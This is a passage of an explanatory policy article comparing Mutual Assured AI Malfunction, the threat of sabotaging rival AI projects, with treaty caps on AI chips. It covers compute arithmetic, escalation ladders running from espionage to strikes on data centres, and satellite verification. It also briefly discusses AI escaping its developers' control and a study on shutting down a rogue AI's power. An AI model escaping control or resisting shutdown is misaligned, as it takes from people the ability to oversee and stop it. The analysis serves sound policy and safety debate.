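# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and negotiated caps on AI chips: two ways to restrain a race to superintelligence

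## What problem are the two proposals meant to solve?

Superintelligence is AI that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they intend to, and security writers now ask what other countries would do if one country were about to build it first. Two proposals for restraining a race to superintelligence have drawn much of the attention.

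The first proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers can watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance, so that no state expects such a bid to succeed. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back.

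The second proposal is a treaty among the great powers that would limit how many AI chips (the specialised processors AI runs on) each may hold. Inspectors would count the chips.

Either scheme could cover any state, but most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the resources that go into AI, describes the two countries in *Geopolitics of AI* as "far ahead of everyone else".

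### The shared premise

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence alone could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and every state's security, including its own, if it loses control. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a motive to stop the project before it finishes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons for fearing a loss of control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated process sets billions of numbers inside the system, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why the system made a given choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. A system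 much more capable than its makers might therefore pursue something they never wanted. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. That is substantial concern among experts about their own field, although most respondents gave lower odds and all were judging a technology that does not yet exist.

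Whether AI would bring dominance is also disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on what would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. In his chapter, James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy all of its opponent's warheads at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions, while the defender could set out decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. So even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring less power than the premise of dominance implies, and rivals would have less reason for sabotage.

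Karl Mueller's chapter gives the best answer to this. Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and a government that fears a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. So it is enough for governments to believe the premise, though they may not. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. It is also unclear how far Fearon's argument, which is about AGI, applies to systems vastly better than humans.

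A state worried about superintelligence may still be unwilling to pause AI development, because its rivals might not pause. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government that pauses alone loses its lead and still faces the same danger, from a system someone else controls. Any government that takes the danger seriously therefore needs a way to restrain the others, and the two proposals differ over what it should be.

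Not everyone agrees that the race needs slowing. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is a long period before AGI when each side has to guess what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, since competitors in a hurry skimp on safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness, though, and both MAIM and a chip treaty would require openness about rival projects.

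### Chips, data centres and compute

Developers train an AI model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both take compute, meaning computing work, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast the hardware does it. This distinction matters a good deal for treaties.

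An AI chip does a very large number of these steps at once. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has become the standard for comparing AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by an H100's. Both speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

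Some arithmetic shows why a serious project needs so many chips. An H100 has a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in that format. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that each achieves half its rated speed, as Scher and colleagues do when they estimate the cost of training. That leaves 10^15 useful FLOP each second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, somewhat smaller than the ones behind the near-frontier models of 2025, would then take

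10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 seconds,

or about 32 years, on one chip. A thousand chips could do it in 12 days.

The leading companies have far more than a thousand chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its capacity for research and training and half for customer inference. The same hardware can do both jobs, so counting chips does not show how they are being used.

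They sit in data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as warehouses full of specialised chips that draw as much power as small cities. The largest can now draw more than that. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware at the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The record for computing capacity at one site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is a doubling every seven months. China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

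Developers put many chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and short, fast connections make that much easier. Many developers divide a site among several users rather than giving all of it to one training run. Research may also reduce the need to keep chips close together. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime, based on Scher and colleagues' draft, that would restrict research on distributed training, which spreads a run across distant sites, because success would make forbidden training harder to find.

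New AI chips also come from a handful of plants that governments already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

This is why both camps focus on hardware. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, but an algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick and can't be photographed by satellite. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that compute is the dominant driver of AI performance and that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical things that a government can control directly. The point about control is hard to dispute, but the one about performance is open to argument, since a state with better algorithms can do more with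 the same chips.

### Deterrence

Deterring a rival means stopping it from doing something by making it expect to end up worse off if it tries. Suppose a river separates two countries. The eastern country fears that the western army will cross, so it announces that it will answer any armed crossing with force. The crossing is the red line, the act that triggers the response. For the warning to work, the eastern country needs the capability to respond, meaning guns and troops that can carry out the threat, and the will to use them. The western generals must also believe that it has both.

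The eastern country can deter an invasion in two ways. It can mine the bank and train its artillery on the bridges so that a crossing would probably fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Or it can aim missiles at the western country's ports, so that the invaders might well take the far bank but would lose more than the land is worth, which is called deterrence by punishment. Sabotaging an AI project is closer to denial, because a wrecked project gives its owner nothing.

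The river is an easy red line to use because both armies know where it is and neither would send tanks across it by accident. A red line for AI would be harder to use because it would have to apply to activity inside a data centre, which a rival cannot easily see.

Mueller uses "denial" and "punishment" the other way round, to describe how a state with an AI project can keep others from attacking it. Denial means hardening or hiding the data centres, and punishment means retaliating against the saboteur. He adds a third approach, reassurance, in which a state can open its projects to view or share technology so that its rival prefers to leave things as they are. A chip treaty is mostly a form of reassurance.

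### Stock caps and use limits

Negotiated limits on AI hardware come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A stock cap limits how many chips, or how much total chip capacity, a state may hold. A use limit restricts what anyone may do with chips, most often by limiting the compute used in a single training run.

Scher and colleagues' draft mainly limits how chips are used. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would let existing chips remain, but any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The threshold of 16 is less extreme than it may seem, because at the speed assumed above, 16 H100s could reach the banned size in about two years.

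Governments have already used thresholds of this kind, though to trigger legal duties rather than as bans. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and that an American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. The American order had a separate threshold for data centres, based on how fast their hardware could compute.

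A treaty that only caps each state's stock at one million H100-equivalents would not limit how the state uses them. A state could comply fully and still carry out a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that Scher and colleagues would forbid. At half their rated speed, a million of these chips perform 10^21 FLOP per second, so on paper they could complete that run in about 17 minutes, though a real run would use a fraction of the chips and take longer. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

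Lowering the cap helps less than one might expect. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes a little over a day. Stretching it to a year would require a cap of about 32 chips, which would effectively be a ban on AI chips. A cap on the number of chips limits how fast a state can compute, but the rule it is meant to enforce limits total computation, and a patient state can eventually reach any total. A cap does constrain very large projects. A run of 10^29 FLOP would occupy all million chips for more than three years, and rivals could do a lot in that time.

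Conversely, a state could break the cap but stay within the use limit by secretly buying a second million chips and using them only to run existing chatbots. Whether this is alarming depends on how quickly the state could switch those chips to training.

The weak point of a limit on how AI chips are used is that a state that expels the inspectors still has its chips and can start a forbidden training run at once. Scher and colleagues admit that under their draft agreement, the time the state then needs to finish the run, called its breakout time, might be too short for others to react. They estimate that if states instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft still lets states keep the chips, because dismantling them would take away AI services people already use and because governments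 are more likely to sign a milder agreement.

Most writing on AI treaties takes a similar approach. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors and most include some form of chip tracking. The closest measure they list to a cap on chip stocks is a limit on chip production. Only two of the eight proposals include one, including Scher and colleagues' draft.

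## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to restrain a rival?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage, unlike a chip treaty, can restrain a rival without governments signing anything, because states can already spy on each other's AI projects and damage them. They argue that states have a strong motive to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, and that the data centres the rival needs are hard to protect. The rival's leaders know this, so they expect sabotage if they make a bid for dominance, and that expectation deters them from trying.

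### Motive and vulnerability

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a Center for AI Safety reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a superintelligence would threaten rivals even if its builder kept control of it. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and they think this speed matters more than any single weapon. In a Lawfare podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says, for example, that AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that weakens the enemy's ability to strike back.

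Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks illustrates it with OpenAI, which he thought had about 200 researchers in early 2025. An AI system that could do their job might run as 100,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which is nominally the labour of ten million researchers. He suggests that superintelligence might follow about a year later. Progress would not speed up in proportion to the added labour, since the copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

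Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state would pull so far ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States, think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and, like Fearon, expect nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks. A reply from the paper's side, in the comments under their article, accepts that states have less reason for sabotage if the gap is sure to stay small. But it argues that if research suddenly speeds up, a lead of a few months could contain what would once have been years of progress. It also says that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack (the paper's term for any act meant to disable a rival's AI project), because theft narrows the gap.

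The motive for sabotage depends heavily on how much automating AI research would speed it up. If the speedup were modest, rivals could keep pace or steal what they lacked, and they would have much less reason to sabotage.

Governments also have to notice the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on its data centres, since this is their ordinary work. That is persuasive about preparation, but political leaders would have to order the attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think leaders might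 risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves rapidly. If so, leaders would be most willing to attack when little time was left to stop the rival.

The second step in the argument is that a project is hard to protect. Data centres above ground have no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles, so a state that wanted to protect its project might bury it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long and pushes the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would rise more than a hundredfold in four years, so a buried site designed to match today's largest would be far behind when it opened. Rivals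 would also have had years to notice the digging and interfere.

A facility shielded by rock is still vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued that making American companies secure against a great power would take many years and make them less competitive. The companies would have to dismiss their Chinese researchers, or move everyone to a guarded site and require security clearances, and he expects they would lose much of their workforce.

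This vulnerability may not last. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article links it to a time of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters". Critics also dispute whether sabotage would achieve enough even now.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of responses, ranked from mild to severe, that rivals should understand in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes one for AI. It starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along the project is. The next step is covert sabotage by insiders or hackers. The rival may blame a technical fault, because training AI models often produces disappointing results anyway. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme before it was publicly known.

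If covert sabotage isn't enough, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks that disrupt a data centre or the services it depends on. The next step is physical strikes on the data centre. The most severe step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

Under the proposal, states would ideally stop short of physical strikes. Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" in the interview, since a state could disable a data centre by less hostile means. Milder steps also give both sides time. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state applying gradually stronger measures to show its growing alarm and readiness to go further, while the rival can still stop.

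MAIM therefore depends on the middle of the escalation ladder, where covert sabotage and cyberattacks sit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, like the idea that MAIM would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. But they warn that better surveillance, some of it driven by AI, may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a state could threaten only missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

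American analysts now discuss these steps openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how AGI would affect competition with China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the study's author, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, suggests that if the United States fell behind, it could try to sabotage China's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. This is nearly the same escalation ladder, although Stokes is writing about AGI rather than superintelligence, and one analyst's list of options is not government policy.

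### Why leaders would hold back

MAIM would work best if nobody ever carried out an attack. The Center for AI Safety says that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. The emphasis seems to have shifted towards threats over time. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper on a web forum, said in an early version that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". By April 2025, it described states threatening sabotage to deter rivals.

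A little arithmetic shows what the threat has to accomplish. Let V be the value a state puts on winning, C the cost of trying, and p the chance that its project survives sabotage. On a simple view, the state tries if

p × V > C.

Suppose V is 100 and C is 10. If leaders think rivals have a 95% chance of wrecking the project, p is 0.05 and the expected gain is 5, less than the cost, so they stay out. If they think the chance is 80%, the expected gain is 20 and they go ahead. The more a state thinks it can win, the more certain sabotage has to look to deter it. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because its case for sabotage rests on the belief that the prize is enormous.

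In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. Either way it ends up without the programme, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues similarly that a determined rival would lose too little from sabotage to be deterred.

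The objection applies strongly to threats of covert sabotage, which may ruin a training run but leave the chips intact. It applies less to threats of lasting damage, because a state that gives up a recursion keeps data centres it could otherwise lose, and can go on using them to sell ordinary AI services.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even if a rival pressed on regardless. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If other states reserved their severest threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose safer ones. And if it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a race and revealing intentions would not prevent a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that a state expecting such a response would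 hold back.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point for a response |
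| Visible threat | States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge their power |
| Known attacker | Usually plain | AI could disguise who is behind an attack |
| Ability to respond survives a first strike | Very likely | Unclear |
| Response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain, since a state can rebuild or move its project |
| Weapon stays under control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape control |
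| Shared understanding | Strong | Not yet |

The paper's defenders think much of this criticism is misplaced. Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the acronym largely as an allusion to mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured destruction deters by threatening punishment after an attack, while MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, since a state acts before its rival has finished building superintelligence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

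This answers the worry about identifying the attacker, because a government that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who did it. The worry about surviving a first strike is also much weaker, because sabotaging a country's AI project wouldn't generally stop that country from sabotaging someone else's. According to the reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, MAIM is about AI projects that are all open to sabotage, not AI systems attacking each other.

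The threat of sabotage is in one respect more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because stopping a rival's project in time would greatly benefit the saboteur. A country that has already been destroyed gains little by launching its missiles, and strategists have worried for decades that an enemy might doubt it would do so.

But preemption needs much better information than retaliation, because a state that retaliates already knows it has been hit. A state that preempts has to guess what its rival's project will become, and it has to act before the rival has superintelligence, since an attack after that may be useless. If it guesses wrong, it either attacks an ordinary business or waits too long. In their reply, the paper's defenders concede that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

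Hendrycks and Khoja also hold MAIM to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, which has had to help prevent war for most of a century. They want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They note that nuclear deterrence has survived even though reality often strained its assumptions.

### Forecast or proposal?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they can't tell whether MAIM describes how states will behave or recommends how they should. Delaney's separate essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* thought the document kept presenting the outcome it favored as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea, as if to bring it about by predicting it.

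The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article admits that the paper "could have been clearer" and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple any AI project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and have a reason to do so if a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should keep their projects open to sabotage even as technology makes it easier to scatter, hide or fortify them.

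*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation the AI powers are already in. Yet in March 2025, just after the paper came out, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar. These statements are consistent only if the paper's claim is about physical vulnerability. Data centres may have been vulnerable for years, but that deters the leading project only if its leaders expect an attack, and Hendrycks's account suggests that in 2025 they had little reason to. Stokes's study suggests that American thinking has shifted since then, but it doesn't show that either government now fears sabotage enough to change its plans.

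States could also refuse to accept vulnerability to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a United States that fortifies its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. The reply in defence of the paper calls such a promise of retaliation plausible but destabilising. If a great power can opt out, mutual vulnerability is partly a choice, and the case for MAIM needs to include reasons for states to choose it.

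Part of that case is moral. Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but people came to accept nuclear deterrence after they had seen what the bomb could do, whereas MAIM requires them to accept sabotage before anyone has seen a superintelligence.

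### Keeping the standoff stable

Without safeguards, rivals that can sabotage each other may do so too early or by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM, so the paper proposes measures to make the standoff safer. The simplest versions of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

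One measure is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that each side knows the steps and knows that the other knows them. Otherwise, a government whose data centre suddenly fails might mistake a limited warning about its AI project for the start of a war. Explaining the ladder doesn't help against people whom threats don't deter, which is one reason *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes tracking chips and keeping them from terrorists.

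Hendrycks also wants the United States to spy more on foreign AI projects and develop better cyberattacks against them. A state with good intelligence is less likely to attack the wrong target, and one with effective cyberattacks has less need for missiles.

A further measure is to build data centres far from cities. During the Cold War, strategists came to favour aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities, so that a war might kill fewer civilians. The same reasoning applies to a data centre and its power supply. If a power station serves both a data centre and a city, disabling it also cuts off the city's electricity, and the city's government will find it much harder to respond calmly.

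Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would also leave their data centres unhardened against attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited each side's defences against nuclear missiles. If one side had built an effective shield, it could have attacked without fearing retaliation, and the other would have built more missiles to get through. A bunker around an AI project could cause similar alarm. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could enforce this rule alone, by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre during construction. Other steps would need consent. For example, states might agree to keep their chips together even if AI development came to need less concentration.

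Inspections would help states tell a data centre running a recursion from one that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The threat of sabotage gives a state some leverage to ask for inspections, since a rival that allows them is less likely to be attacked over a misunderstanding.

No company wants a foreign inspector to read its code, however. The paper suggests giving part of the job to an AI system, which would examine the code and activity at a site and report only whether the site was following the rules. A human inspector would remember any trade secrets they saw, but the states could restrict what the AI system passes on. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative, and both sides would need to trust the system.

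They also suggest joint off-switches, which would give rival states a shared way to shut down a dangerous project. Even a single government would find this hard at present. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its owner's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They also found that on-site backup power had kept data centres running when the grid connection failed in two recent cases. A joint switch would have to overcome such problems in two countries that distrust each other.

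Several of these measures need almost as much cooperation as a chip treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but they think deterrence has to come first. They argue that states won't rush to allow inspections without a strong reason, which the prospect of sabotage provides, and that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. This is a reasonable account of how cooperation might start, but it assumes that governments under threat will open their data centres rather than fortify them.

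### The alternatives they reject, and how the standoff would end

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare their approach with three others. One, the hands-off strategy, would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that rules would slow American companies and help China, and that AI favours defenders over attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject this strategy because it would let anyone who could pay, including hostile states and terrorists, obtain systems that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

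The second strategy is a voluntary moratorium, in which developers halt either now or when tests reveal a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this is unrealistic because militaries want those abilities. Even if states signed a treaty, it argues, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too, unless the treaty was backed by verification and a threat of force. Hendrycks told Frazier that competitive pressure largely determines what AI companies do and that he doesn't expect them to halt voluntarily.

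This is a good argument against a pause that relies on trust, but it is much weaker against a treaty with inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on monitored facilities for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verified agreements. They differ from many treaty advocates mainly in thinking that states won't reach or keep such agreements unless sabotage is a real threat.

The third rejected strategy is a monopoly, in which one country builds superintelligence first and then dictates terms. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret. Hendrycks thinks nobody could repeat that secrecy today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top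 researchers vanished. China would have a warning and a target, and the authors don't believe it would wait quietly.

MAIM's proponents don't expect the standoff to last forever, or superintelligence to stay forbidden. While it lasts, Hendrycks imagines the great powers competing over robots, drones and chip manufacturing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after each had stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly. States might eventually agree to begin an intelligence recursion together, though Hendrycks puts this much later. Several countries would supervise it, proceed slowly, accept very little risk, and negotiate in advance how to share the benefits. Until then, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, and the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

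## Can a rival tell what a data centre is being used for?

MAIM depends on each state knowing roughly what its rivals are building. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. The satellite claim is easier to check, because Epoch AI already looks for data centres this way and publishes what it finds.

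### What shows from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to disguise. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, and from above it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid. This combination distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a site and confirmed it by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

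The cooling equipment also roughly indicates how much computing a site can do, because it has to remove the heat from the chips. The researchers use the size and fans of each cooling unit to estimate how much heat it can remove, multiply by the number of units, and allow for heat from other equipment. The result is the power available to the computing hardware, which they divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips.

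Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It thinks that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimating computing speed from power usually involves guessing which chips are inside, and chips differ a lot in how much power they use for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at Omaha and about 2.1 at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

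Horinger is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested it was still running. Cars parked outside another building helped show that it had opened by May. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing hardware and 81,000 H100-equivalents. A local government notice helped Epoch AI estimate when the next building would open.

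Still, satellites cannot easily find every data centre. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing from it. It is also hard to learn much about some buildings from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

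Intelligence agencies have better satellites than a research group can hire, and they can intercept messages and recruit informants. The biggest sites are also becoming easier to spot, because the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A state whose project needed one of the world's largest data centres would find it very hard to hide the building.

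Chip purchases are another outside sign. Epoch AI now uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Smuggling makes such records less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that banned chips used by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sat in data centres in other countries until they cleared inspection, and were then taken apart and shipped to China.

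### What stays hidden

Outsiders may know a data centre's size without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's power and computing capacity, but labels its listed user, Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though the site is in the United States, where many permits are public. AI companies often rent computing capacity from other companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

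A rival would find it even harder to tell what the users are doing, because the same chips can be used for research, training models or serving customers. Press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than training its released models or serving customers.

This is a serious problem for a state trying to detect an intelligence recursion, because the hardware would be doing much the same work as in an ordinary research lab. The difference is whether people or AI systems direct the research, and a rival could not tell that by observing the cooling towers.

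*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building chips that can be locked into a mode of operation, such as training or inference, and need authorisation to switch. Such chips could help confirm a state's claim that a site only serves customers. They would help much less at a site with permission to train models, where a rival needs to know who or what is doing the research. Checks on customers could also help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme to identify who is using computing capacity, because otherwise it cannot know how China is using its own.

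Even the people running a project may not know how it will turn out. David Abecassis points out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also become considerably more capable after its main training, as developers refine it or build software that lets it carry out longer tasks. A foreign spy who read all of the developers' messages would still share their uncertainty, and might also misread their optimism.

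Outsiders tend to learn about the work inside a data centre from people or intercepted communications. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an unnamed senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained an unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. If the claim is true, American intelligence had learned more than a satellite could show, although knowing which chips trained a model is not enough to tell how capable it is.

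In July 2026, a transcript leaked in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing resources and how it trains its models. Such a leak can be very detailed, but the speaker may be mistaken or boasting. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* assesses how far to believe the main technical claims.

### When hardware is a poor guide to progress

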